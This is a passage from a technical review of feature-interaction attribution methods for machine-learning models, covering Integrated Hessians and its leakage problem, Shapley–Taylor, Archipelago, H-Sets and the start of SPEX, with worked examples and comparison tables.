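The integral is the model's average slope in feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the change in feature i from the start of the line to the end. In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so the score is the feature's weight times its change.

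Completeness follows from the chain rule. The output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of the slope in that feature times its speed, xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Integrating one feature's term from t = 0 to t = 1 gives that feature's score, so the scores add up to the integral of the whole rate, which is f(x) − f(x′). In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over points on the line, typically 20 to 300 according to Sarpong and Commey. One backward pass through a neural network gives the slopes in all features at once, so the number of passes per point doesn't depend on the number of features.

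However, the slopes have to exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). The whole line between these points runs along the crease where x₁ = x₂, and the function has no slope there.

The straight line is also a choice. Sarpong and Commey show that the scores satisfy completeness along any smooth path between the same two points, but that different paths divide the total differently. For the product x₁x₂ with the baseline (0, 0), if feature 1 moves before feature 2, feature 2 gets the whole product, because the output stays at 0 until feature 2 moves. The Shapley value averages a feature's scores over all paths that move one feature at a time. Integrated Gradients uses only the straight line, on which all features move together, each at a speed proportional to its total change.

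### Dividing a product by its exponents

The two methods differ most clearly on monomials, which are products of powers such as x₁x₂². For the monomial x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ with a baseline of zero, feature 1 contributes a × tᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹ × x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ to the rate at which the output changes at time t. Integrating over t gives feature 1 a share of a/(a + b) and feature 2 a share of b/(a + b), so Integrated Gradients divides a monomial in proportion to its exponents.

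Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value on x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at the input (2, 2), where the output is 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value gives each feature half of the output. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 to feature 1 and 1/101 to feature 2, a split they consider much fairer. Raising x₁ by one per cent multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising x₂ by one per cent increases it by only one per cent. But returning either feature to its baseline brings the output to zero, so in that sense the two matter equally. The Shapley value depends only on comparisons in which features are returned to their baselines.

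If no feature has an exponent above 1, all the shares within each product are equal, and the two methods agree.

The rule for monomials determines the whole method for a wide class of models. An analytic function equals its Taylor series, which is a sum of monomials. Networks built from analytic functions such as the sigmoid are also analytic. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that a method's scores for monomials determine its scores for all analytic functions if the method is linear and its scores for successive Taylor approximations converge to its scores for the function itself. Integrated Gradients is the only such method that divides each monomial among its features in proportion to their exponents.

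Integrated Gradients uses slopes, but it still has the limits of order 1. At (1, 1), it gives the models x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₁² + x₂ the same scores of 1 and 1, just as the Shapley value does.

### Attributing the attribution

A network that computes "exclusive or" illustrates what single-feature scores miss. Its output is high when exactly one of two binary features is on. When both are on, the output is at its baseline level, and Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of 0, just as it does when both are off.

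The score φᵢ(x) is itself a function of the input, so *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) applies Integrated Gradients to φᵢ, just as to the model. The result, Γᵢⱼ, measures how much of feature i's score is due to feature j.

The derivation takes two steps. First, find the slope of φᵢ in another feature j. A small change in xⱼ moves the point x′ + α(x − x′) by only α times as much, so a factor α appears:

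∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ (x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Second, average this slope over points x′ + β(x − x′) on the line from the baseline to the input. At such a point feature i has travelled only β of its distance, and the inner line ends there too, so the model's argument becomes x′ + αβ(x − x′). Multiplying by the distance that feature j travels gives

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

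Integrated Hessians is named after the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. When i = j, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ also changes with xᵢ, so the product rule adds a second term, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the double integral of ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The result is a table with one row and one column per feature. Row i sums to φᵢ, because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and φᵢ is zero at the baseline. The whole table therefore sums to f(x) − f(x′). If the second derivatives are continuous, Γᵢⱼ equals Γⱼᵢ, and the score of the unordered pair {i, j} is their sum.

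For the "exclusive or" network with both features on, each diagonal entry is 5.48 and each of the two entries for the pair is −5.48. With both features off, every entry is zero. Second derivatives taken only at the input would not reveal the interaction, because the network's output is flat at all four corners and bends between them.

When there is no natural baseline, Janizek and colleagues average Integrated Hessians over many baselines drawn from the training data and call the result Expected Hessians.

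### Networks without second derivatives

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which makes the output piecewise linear. Second derivatives are then zero everywhere except at the boundaries between linear pieces, where they do not exist. For example, the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1). Changing either feature alone from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, so the Möbius transform assigns the whole increase to the pair, while the formula for Integrated Hessians assigns the pair 0.

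Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU, in the trained network and only for the explanation, with the smooth function

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz)).

The constant β sets how sharp the bend is. As β grows, the function approaches ReLU, and the scores in the example approach 0.33 for each feature and 0.35 for the pair. The scores sum to 1 again and the interaction becomes visible, although the pair receives only part of it.

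A smaller β makes the integral easier to approximate. For a network with one layer, they prove a bound on the number of points needed that grows with the square of β, and randomly initialised networks with five and ten hidden layers behaved similarly. But a smaller β also makes the explained model differ more from the original. They cite a proof by Dombrowski and colleagues that the replacement barely changes a network's outputs and first-order attributions, but the proof doesn't cover the second-order scores.

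### What the experiments found

Janizek and colleagues first measured how long it took to score every pair of features for 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network. With 500 features, they estimated that even a rough sampling of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians was far faster, and with many features it also became faster than several simpler methods, because graphics processors can compute the second derivatives in parallel.

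To test accuracy, they generated data with 10 features and a label that was a weighted sum of 20 pair effects, such as xᵢxⱼ or tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ). After training a network on the data, they had each method rank the pairs. They worked down each ranking, multiplied one pair's effect after another by random noise, and retrained the network each time. A better ranking makes the error rise sooner. Integrated Hessians beat four heuristic methods on all five kinds of pair effect and did about as well as the Shapley interaction index and Shapley–Taylor. For products, averaging over many baselines gave better rankings than using one, and baselines from the training data worked best. The test measures only the order of the pairs, not whether their scores are the right size.

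"Explaining Explanations" compares two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, called it positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A small convolutional network called it negative with 97.6% confidence, and its strongest interactions were negative ones, such as "movie" with "bad". These interaction scores suggest why DistilBERT handles the negation and the convolutional network doesn't.

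Another example shows saturation. DistilBERT is 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" is negative, and adding "terrible", "awful" and "horrible" raises this only to 99.84%. Each adjective interacts negatively with "movie", but the adjectives interact positively with one another because "bad" alone nearly reaches the total that all four share. The negative interaction between "a" and "good" in a review praising a "good script" is harder to explain. The study lists saturation, larger interactions and an odd habit of the model as possible reasons.

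The most persuasive result comes from medicine, because the data allowed an independent check. A network used 12,362 measurements to predict how patients' leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. It showed a negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, and the strength of this interaction varied between patients. Janizek and colleagues then calculated the actual synergy from single-drug measurements that the network had never received. The interaction scores were higher in the samples where the two drugs reinforced each other (p = 0.0002).

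### Repeating the operation to reach any order

Janizek and colleagues noted that Integrated Gradients could be applied more than twice but did not pursue the idea. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defined the order-k version in 2023. Butler, Feng and Djurić based a theory on this repeated application in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025).

The Integrated Gradients attribution to feature i can be treated as an operator Aᵢ, which turns one function of the input into another. A first-order attribution is Aᵢf, a second-order one is AᵢAⱼf, which is Integrated Hessians, and a third-order one is AᵢAⱼAₖf. The operators are linear, and like derivatives, they give the same result in either order.

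Lower orders are sums of higher ones:

Aᵢf = Σ AᵢAⱼf, summed over all features j, including i.

Summing third-order scores over one index likewise gives second-order scores, so a reader can always recover the coarser explanation exactly from the finer one. With Faith-Shap, by contrast, a pair can show synergy at one order and redundancy at the next. If the model is additive, all mixed entries are zero and AᵢAᵢf equals Aᵢf, so applying the attribution a second time adds no information.

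Butler and colleagues tested this on 500 noisy samples of the function

3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈.

They fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, and computed its scores up to order 3. The first-order scores were approximately the same whether they calculated them directly or by summing second-order scores, and the higher-order scores matched the structure of the formula. Second-order scores show the term 3x₁x₂x₃ as three linked pairs, just as they would show three separate pair effects, but third-order scores distinguish the two cases.

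They also explained the predicted prices of three houses in Taipei and drew each house's second-order scores as a graph, with features as nodes and interactions as links. The first-order scores differed between the houses, but the graphs were similar and showed interactions among distance to the metro, number of shops and latitude. Three houses are too few to tell whether this holds across the city.

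This algebra is tidy, but it already produces n³ entries at order 3, and some are hard to interpret. A₁A₁A₂f and A₁A₂A₂f both concern features 1 and 2, and Butler and colleagues concede that the difference between them is not intuitive. They suggest adding such entries together for display.

### Leakage

The diagonal entry Γᵢᵢ looks like the effect of feature i by itself, and Janizek and colleagues describe it as the main effect left after subtracting all interactions. An example from Baniecki and colleagues shows that this reading is wrong. Let

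f = x₁ + I, where I = x₁x₂²,

with a baseline of zero. Feature 1 alone contributes x₁, feature 2 alone contributes nothing, and I is a pure interaction.

Integrated Gradients splits I between the features in proportion to their exponents, so feature 1 scores x₁ + I/3 and feature 2 scores 2I/3. Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients again to each score. The first score, x₁ + I/3, splits into x₁ + I/9 for feature 1 and 2I/9 for feature 2. The second, 2I/3, splits into 2I/9 for feature 1 and 4I/9 for feature 2. Integrated Hessians therefore gives x₁ + I/9 to feature 1, 4I/9 to feature 2, and 2I/9 + 2I/9 = 4I/9 to the pair.

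At the input (1, 3), the output is 10 and the interaction I is 9. Feature 2 gets a single score of 4, although keeping only feature 2 leaves the output at 0. The pair also gets 4, so the other 5/9 of the interaction has leaked into the single-feature scores. Every method of order 1 has to assign interactions to single features, but here the pair has its own score, which could have held all of I.

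The cause is that the second application moves every feature again, including the one whose score it is explaining. The function I/3 still depends on both features, so each of them receives a share. One can picture the calculation as two random draws, with feature 1 coming up a third of the time and feature 2 two thirds of the time. The pair gets credit only if the draws pick different features, which has probability 4/9. More draws reduce the leakage but never end it:

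| Applications | Share of I for feature 1 | Share of I for feature 2 | Share of I for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | – |
| 2 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 1/27 | 8/27 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/81 | 16/81 | 64/81 |

The diagonal entry measures how much feature 2's score depends on feature 2's own value. This dependence is large in x₁x₂², but the entry does not measure the effect of feature 2 alone. Leakage also helps explain why the ranking test did not expose the problem. With a baseline of zero, every simple product xᵢxⱼ loses exactly half of its effect to single features, so the order of the pairs does not change.

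### The same fault in the recursive Shapley value

Applying the Shapley value twice, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the recursive Shapley value, has the same result, so slopes are not the cause. Each application splits an interaction equally among its members, so each draw is now equally likely to pick any of them. In the example, feature 1 gets x₁ + I/4, feature 2 gets I/4 and the pair gets I/2.

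The effect is serious in the three-word example. Integrated Hessians splits the pair effect of 4 into 1 for "never", 1 for "fails" and 2 for the pair. It splits the triple effect of 3 into 1/3 for each word and 2/3 for each pair.

| | Recursive Shapley | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.33 | −1 |
| fails | −0.67 | −2 |
| impress | 3.33 | 3 |
| never, fails | 2.67 | 5 |
| never, impress | 0.67 | 1 |
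| fails, impress | 0.67 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 7 |
| R² | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The individual score for "never" is positive, although the word alone lowers the output by 1. Even with separate scores for pairs, the explanation predicts the outputs for the masked sentences only slightly better than the equal-weight additive fit, which had an R² of 0.66.

### Two repairs

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose that a method of order k should give each pure interaction of up to k features entirely to its own set. The simplest way is to separate those interactions first. Augmented Integrated Hessians uses the Möbius transform to assign every single-feature and pair effect directly, then applies Integrated Hessians only to what remains. In the example nothing remains, so the scores are x₁ for feature 1, 0 for feature 2 and I for the pair. The same change makes the recursive Shapley value meet the requirement.

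Their other method, Sum of Powers, also handles larger interactions differently. It divides them only among sets of size k, as Shapley–Taylor does, but in proportion to the exponents in each set. At order 2, it scores a pair of features i and j by keeping i at its input value and using a Shapley value over the other features to measure how much j adds to i's Integrated Gradients score. It then adds the same measurement with i and j exchanged. In the example, keeping feature 2 raises the score of feature 1 from x₁ to x₁ + I/3, and keeping feature 1 raises the score of feature 2 from 0 to 2I/3. These increases sum to I, which is the pair's score.

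The repairs differ on interactions of more than two features. For x₁x₂x₃², the shares at order 2 are as follows.

| | Augmented Integrated Hessians | Sum of Powers | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| {1, 3} | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| {2, 3} | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/3 |

Janizek and colleagues defend the original method by pointing out that its scores add up to Integrated Gradients row by row. At order 2, a word's Shapley–Taylor single score plus half the sum of its pair scores likewise gives its Shapley value, although Janizek and colleagues say that Shapley–Taylor offers no such link. Baniecki and colleagues prove a similar result for Sum of Powers, where the two parts of each pair score, together with the single scores, add up to Integrated Gradients. A method can therefore avoid leakage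 and still keep the link. The meta-attributions of Baniecki and colleagues extend the construction to other attribution methods.

The stronger argument for Integrated Hessians is that it needs only second derivatives along one line, whereas the exact formula for Sum of Powers requires Integrated Gradients scores for exponentially many sets of kept features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn develop both repairs theoretically and do not test them on trained networks.

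### Does Shapley–Taylor approximate Integrated Hessians?

Sarpong and Commey write in their July 2026 taxonomy that the Shapley–Taylor index of order 2 approximates the integral in Integrated Hessians by sampling sets of features. They credit Janizek and colleagues with a theorem relating the index to Integrated Hessians, but neither theorem in the Janizek article concerns such a relation.

The example x₁ + I contradicts the statement. The last column gives the scores at the input (1, 3).

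| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Pair | At (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Shapley | x₁ + I/4 | I/4 | I/2 | 3.25, 2.25, 4.5 |
| Integrated Hessians | x₁ + I/9 | 4I/9 | 4I/9 | 2, 4, 4 |
| Shapley–Taylor | x₁ | 0 | I | 1, 0, 9 |
| Sum of Powers | x₁ | 0 | I | 1, 0, 9 |

The Shapley–Taylor scores here are exact, so no amount of further sampling would bring them closer to those of Integrated Hessians.

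The exponents do not cause the disagreement either, because Shapley–Taylor and Integrated Hessians also disagree on models without powers. For such a model, let D(p) be a pair's interaction at a fraction p of the way from the baseline to the input. Shapley–Taylor averages D(p) with weight 2(1 − p), which is largest at the baseline. In Integrated Hessians, p is the product αβ of the two integration variables, and working out how often each value occurs gives the weight −2p ln p. This is zero at the baseline and largest at about p = 0.37. More importantly, the Shapley–Taylor weight integrates to 1 and the Integrated Hessians weight to 1/2. If D(p) is constant, as for a simple product of two features, Integrated Hessians therefore gives the pair exactly half of its Shapley–Taylor score.

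The two methods can still rank pairs alike, as they did in the experiment with simulated data. But on models without powers, the recursive Shapley value matches Integrated Hessians exactly, and Sum of Powers matches Shapley–Taylor.

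## Archipelago: scoring a set as a whole

Integrated Hessians gives positive scores to pairs of adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". These scores correctly measure redundancy, but someone who sees a positive score for "bad, terrible" in a negative review is likely to read it as praise. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, argue that the strength of an interaction is separate from what the features contribute to the output, and that Shapley–Taylor and Integrated Hessians use one number for both. Their method, Archipelago, first finds groups of interacting features and then scores each group as a whole by its effect on the output. It gives the pairs of adjectives negative scores.

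### Surplus, total and average

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn distinguish the marginal, total and average interactions of a set. The marginal interaction is the set's surplus over its parts, which in its simplest form is the Möbius coefficient m(S). The total interaction is the sum of the coefficients of all the set's non-empty subsets, which equals v(S) − v(∅). An average interaction is a weighted sum of the same coefficients.

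The single words "never" and "fails" have coefficients −1 and −2, and the pair has coefficient 4. The surplus is therefore 4, the total is −1 − 2 + 4 = 1, and the equally weighted average is 1/3.

Fumagalli and colleagues describe another kind of average, which treats the set as a single unit and averages its joint effect over contexts. For "never" and "fails", this average is 2.5, the Shapley value of the two words merged into one.

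| Set | Surplus | Total | Average over contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| never, impress | 0 | 2 | 5.5 |
| fails, impress | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |
| never, fails, impress | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The columns rank the pairs differently. "Never" and "impress" have the largest total of any pair, although they have no surplus at all.

### Scoring with ArchAttribute

ArchAttribute, the scoring half of Archipelago, scores a set by its total, which is the output with only that set present minus the baseline output. This takes two model runs for a set of any size, and all sets share the baseline run. Computing a surplus requires the output for every subset, which means 1,024 runs for a set of ten features.

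Archipelago also keeps its sets disjoint, so it returns at most n scores, even though a single set can contain all n features. The explanation can therefore stay short even when its order is very high.

Take the phrase "not very bad", which Tsang and colleagues use as an example. ArchAttribute masks "not" when scoring "very bad", because "not" would interact with the other two words. Tsang and colleagues count this as an advantage because the score does not depend on the rest of the input. But the score therefore describes "very bad" by itself, even though "not" reverses its meaning in the actual sentence.

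One could instead remove the set from the full input and measure how far the output falls. For "never" and "fails", this gives 7 − 3 = 4, which happens to equal the surplus.

Keeping only a few features can also produce inputs that make no sense. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) raise this objection in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* for models that answer questions about a paragraph. If only two or three words of the question and paragraph remain, there may be no question left to answer, and we learn little from the output about how the model handles real questions.

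### Finding the sets with ArchDetect

ArchDetect looks for interacting pairs using the discrete derivative Δᵢⱼ(T), which is zero when the effects of i and j simply add up in the context T. A thorough search would check every context, but ArchDetect uses only two. In one, all other features are absent, and in the other, all of them are present. The strength of a pair is

½ [Δᵢⱼ(∅)² + Δᵢⱼ(R)²] / (hᵢ² hⱼ²),

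where R is the set of all other features and hᵢ is the distance between feature i's input and baseline values. Tsang and colleagues set hᵢ and hⱼ to 1 for text and images.

"Never" and "fails" have derivatives of 4 and 7, so the pair's strength is (16 + 49)/2 = 32.5. The other two pairs each have derivatives of 0 and 3 and a strength of 4.5. Squaring discards the sign, but it also stops opposite effects from cancelling. In the majority vote among three features, for example, every pair has a Shapley interaction index of 0 but an ArchDetect strength of 1.

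ArchDetect then merges overlapping pairs. If it finds {1, 2} and {2, 3}, it forms {1, 2, 3}. This recovers larger interactions without searching for them, because whenever several features interact, every pair of them interacts in some context. Merging can also join features that do not interact with each other. For example, it puts features 1 and 3 in the same set for x₁x₂ + x₂x₃.

With at least five features, the two contexts require n² + n + 2 model runs. That is 422 runs for 20 features, compared with about a million for all subsets. Scoring each merged set then takes at most one more run.

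The saving depends on Tsang and colleagues' stated assumption that interactions requiring a particular mixture of present and absent features are unlikely. To see how this can fail, suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly three of four features are present, 2 when all four are, and 0 otherwise. For every pair, the derivative is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 when the other two features are absent and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 when they are present. ArchDetect would keep the four features separate, each with a total effect of 0, and leave the output of 2 unexplained.

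To test the assumption, Tsang and colleagues added more contexts for a BERT sentiment model and an image classifier, and checked whether the strongest five or ten pairs changed. The second context changed the list considerably, and further contexts changed it much less. This is encouraging, although any running average becomes more stable as more values are added.

They also tested detection on four artificial functions of 40 features, measuring it by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the pairs and about 0.5 for a random one. ArchDetect scored 1.0 on all four functions. The Shapley interaction index scored 1.0 on a sum of products but only 0.50 to 0.51 on the other three functions, which change their output only when a whole group of features has particular values. Shapley–Taylor scored 1.0 on the sum of products and between 0.55 and 0.78 on the other three.

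These functions suit ArchDetect's two contexts, and the comparison reveals more about estimation than about the indices themselves. In the second function, each of two groups of 20 features changes the output by 2 when the group is complete. The exact Shapley interaction index would rank the pairs perfectly, giving at least 2/19 to every pair within a group and 0 to all others. But calculating it exactly from the definition would take 2⁴⁰ runs, so the poor results must come from approximation.

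### When the totals add up

Totals satisfy completeness if the model is a constant plus a sum of functions, one for each separate set of features. Tsang and colleagues prove this by considering the case where only one set is present. All the other functions then have their baseline values, which cancel when we subtract the baseline output. The set's total is therefore the change in its own function, and these changes sum to the change in the output.

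If an interaction involves features from more than one set, no set's score includes it. Suppose a threshold keeps only the strongest pair in the three-word example. The sets are then {never, fails}, which scores 1, and {impress}, which scores 3. The scores sum to 4, but the output is 7, because neither score includes the triple's coefficient of 3.

With no threshold, ArchDetect merges all three words into one set, whose total is 7. Completeness holds, but the explanation only repeats the output. Tsang and colleagues use a cut-off in their illustrations, merging the three strongest pairs for sentences and the five strongest for images, so completeness may not hold for the explanations they show.

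The sets also have to be disjoint. If we scored every non-empty set of words by its total, the scores would sum to 11, because the total for a larger set includes the effects of the smaller sets inside it.

### The Set Attribution axiom

Tsang and colleagues propose an axiom, Set Attribution, for models that are sums of functions of disjoint sets of features, where each function is zero somewhere. It requires the score of each set to equal the value of its function. For x₁x₂ + x₃, the set {1, 2} should get the score x₁x₂ and feature 3 should get the score x₃.

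As stated, the axiom fixes each part's score only up to a constant. One could also write the model as (x₁x₂ + 5) + (x₃ − 5), and each part would still be zero for some input. The result for ArchAttribute avoids this problem by also requiring each part to be zero at the baseline.

To show that surplus indices violate the axiom, Tsang and colleagues use the function

ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) + ReLU(x₂) + 1,

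where ReLU(z) is max(0, z). They say {1, 3} should score ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) and feature 2 should score ReLU(x₂) + 1. Both the Shapley interaction index and Shapley–Taylor at order 2 give {1, 3} its surplus instead, and no baseline makes this equal to ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) for every input.

For example, let x₁ and x₃ be 1 at the input, with baseline values of −1 and 0. The first ReLU is then 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Changing only feature 1 gives 2, and changing only feature 3 gives 1. The total effect of {1, 3} is 3, and its surplus is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0.

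The counterexample is flawed because ReLU(x₂) + 1 is never zero and so does not meet the axiom's condition. ArchAttribute also cannot give feature 2 this score, since it subtracts the constant along with the baseline output. Dropping the final 1 from the function fixes the problem and leaves the argument about {1, 3} unchanged.

Still, the axiom gives little independent reason to prefer totals, because once the baseline fixes the constants, the value it requires is the set's total effect. A surplus fails the axiom because it measures something else. Adding the single scores of 2 and 1 to the pair's surplus of 0 recovers the total of 3. Tsang and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients also satisfies the axiom if one sums its scores within each set.

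### What a total hides

The surpluses cannot be recovered from the total, because different surpluses can add up to the same total. A pair has a total of 1 if each feature adds 0.5 independently, if neither feature has any effect without the other, or if the coefficients are −1, −2 and 4, as with "never" and "fails". Removing one feature would have very different effects in these three models.

ArchDetect supplies part of the missing information, since a set of several features appears only if some of them interact. But the set's score does not show how strong the interaction is, or whether it is synergy or redundancy. For a pair, it would be easy to report the surplus alongside the score, because ArchDetect has already run the model on the four inputs needed to compute it.

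How features are grouped also matters. For one film review, Tsang and colleagues vary the number of pairs to merge. "Predictable" and "but" are negative at first, then join "jumps" and "with style" in a positive set. A reader who saw only the last version would not know that "predictable" alone counted against the film.

### Agreement with human labels

Tsang and colleagues compared attribution scores with human labels. For text, they correlated the scores with sentiment ratings of words and phrases from film reviews. For images, they used AUC to measure how well the scores identified the segments that belonged to the predicted class. The results below cover the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores.

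| Method | Words | Phrases | Image segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.745 | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Removing the set from the full input | 0.333 | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.473 | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Sampling Occlusion | 0.670 | 0.794 | – |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.657 | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.160 | −0.018 | 0.530 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.128 | – |

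The low phrase correlations for the last three methods are expected, because a rating of the phrase "very bad" describes the sentiment of the whole phrase, which is close to what a total measures, while a surplus measures only what the combination adds. The comparisons with Integrated Gradients and with Sampling Occlusion, a method for scoring unbroken phrases, are more informative, and ArchAttribute's lead is smaller in both.

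The word scores also suggest that approximation affected the results. For a single word, the exact Shapley–Taylor score equals the Shapley interaction index when computed at order 1 and the ArchAttribute score when computed at any higher order. But the correlation was 0.657 for Shapley–Taylor, 0.160 for the Shapley interaction index and 0.745 for ArchAttribute, so sampling error or differences in set-up must explain part of the gap.

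### Do people understand set scores better?

Agreement with labels does not show that people understand an explanation. No published controlled study appears to compare how well people understand set scores, pair scores and single scores. The survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) describes interactions among several features as often hard to visualise and understand, and calls for more advanced user studies.

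The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-specialists. Only a few participants correctly interpreted a heatmap of how two features jointly affect a prediction, and participants wanted to choose which pairs to look at. But a heatmap covers many possible values of both features, so it is harder to read than one score for a pair.

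One problem with single-word scores is that people's ratings of a word's importance depend partly on the scores of the words beside it, as *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports. The influence differs according to whether the neighbour belongs to the same phrase, so people may already combine word scores into phrase scores in their heads. An explicit score for the phrase could replace this guesswork.

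Ye and colleagues tested the usefulness of explanations without human readers, by changing facts in question-answering examples and checking whether the original explanation predicted how the model would respond. In one example, the model answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries, and it still did so after they changed "documentary" to "romance" in the text. Two single-word methods had given "documentary" high scores, while a pair method based on the model's attention had correctly suggested that the word did not matter. Pair scores predicted the model's behaviour better than single-word scores across the three settings they studied.

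### H-Sets

Archipelago usually divides an image into coarse segments before looking for interactions. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) searches among individual pixels instead. The method divides the image into regions with a segmentation model. Within a region, it starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score, adds pixels whose second derivative with the starting pixel exceeds a threshold, and repeats the search from the strongest of these. A set can grow to 2,000 pixels on ImageNet (everyday photographs) or 3,000 on CUB (bird photographs). The explanation contains five sets.

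Only positive second derivatives pass the threshold, so redundant pairs do not qualify. To score a set, the method samples subsets of its pixels. It measures the slope of the output in the direction of each subset, along the line from baseline to input, and adds up the absolute values.

Mehrotra and colleagues present this as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, the surplus. But the formula has no alternating signs to remove the effects of smaller subsets, so the score is closer to a total or an average. For example, the pair would get a positive score in the purely additive model x₁ + x₂. Taking absolute values also breaks two properties they claim for the method. Reversing the sign of a model's output leaves all scores unchanged, so the method is not linear. And the scores cannot always sum to at most the change in output, because that change may be negative.

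They measured faithfulness by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with estimates based on the surrounding pixels and recording how far the model's performance fell. Higher values are better. The table's results for DeepLIFT, an order-1 method, come from the supplement to *H-Sets*.

| Images and network | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Archipelago | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
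| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| CUB, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

H-Sets does better than Archipelago in every row, but DeepLIFT does better than H-Sets in two. On the bird photographs, Integrated Gradients comes close to H-Sets and takes less than 0.3 seconds per image. H-Sets takes 16 to 46 seconds on average, and Archipelago takes 6 to 14.

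The test is also a weak measure of the set scores. H-Sets combines them into one map with a value for each pixel, and the test uses only the ranking of pixels in that map. The choice of starting pixels strongly affects this ranking. Starting from random pixels lowered faithfulness from 0.65 to 0.50 for VGG on the bird photographs, but faithfulness stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 for MobileNet on ImageNet as the interaction threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.8. Much of the method's success may therefore come from Integrated Gradients, which chooses the starting pixels, and less from the interactions.

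## SPEX and its successors: interactions among hundreds of inputs

H-Sets avoids scoring every pair of pixels by searching outwards from a few starting points. Most interaction methods instead keep a score for every set of up to k features. Fumagalli and colleagues' SHAP-IQ, for example, reuses each model run for every score but still has to keep an estimate for every set, and regression methods solve for all the scores at once. In tests of such methods, Kang and colleagues could compute fourth-order scores for inputs of up to 15 features, third-order scores for up to 31 and second-order scores for up to 63.

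SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer) does not need the full list of feature sets. It assumes that only a few sets matter and chooses its masks so that the outputs reveal which ones. It can explain inputs of about 1,000 features, and the sets it finds usually have fewer than five members.

### The Fourier expansion

SPEX writes the value function as a sum in which every set of features T has a coefficient F(T):

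v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^(|S ∩ T|), summed over all sets T.

The factor after F(T) is +1 if S contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. Adding any member of T to the input therefore reverses the sign of T's term. In the Möbius expansion, by contrast, the term for T is zero until all of T's members are present. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all 2ⁿ masks:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) v(S), summed over all sets S.

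The table compares the two kinds of coefficient in the three-word example.

| Set | Möbius m | Fourier F | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.375 | – |
| never | −1 | −0.875 | 11.4% |
| fails | −2 | −0.375 | 2.1% |
| impress | 3 | −1.875 | 52.2% |
| never, fails | 4 | 1.375 | 28.1% |
| never, impress | 0 | 0.375 | 2.1% |
| fails, impress | 0 | 0.375 | 2.1% |
| never, fails, impress | 3 | −0.375 | 2.1% |

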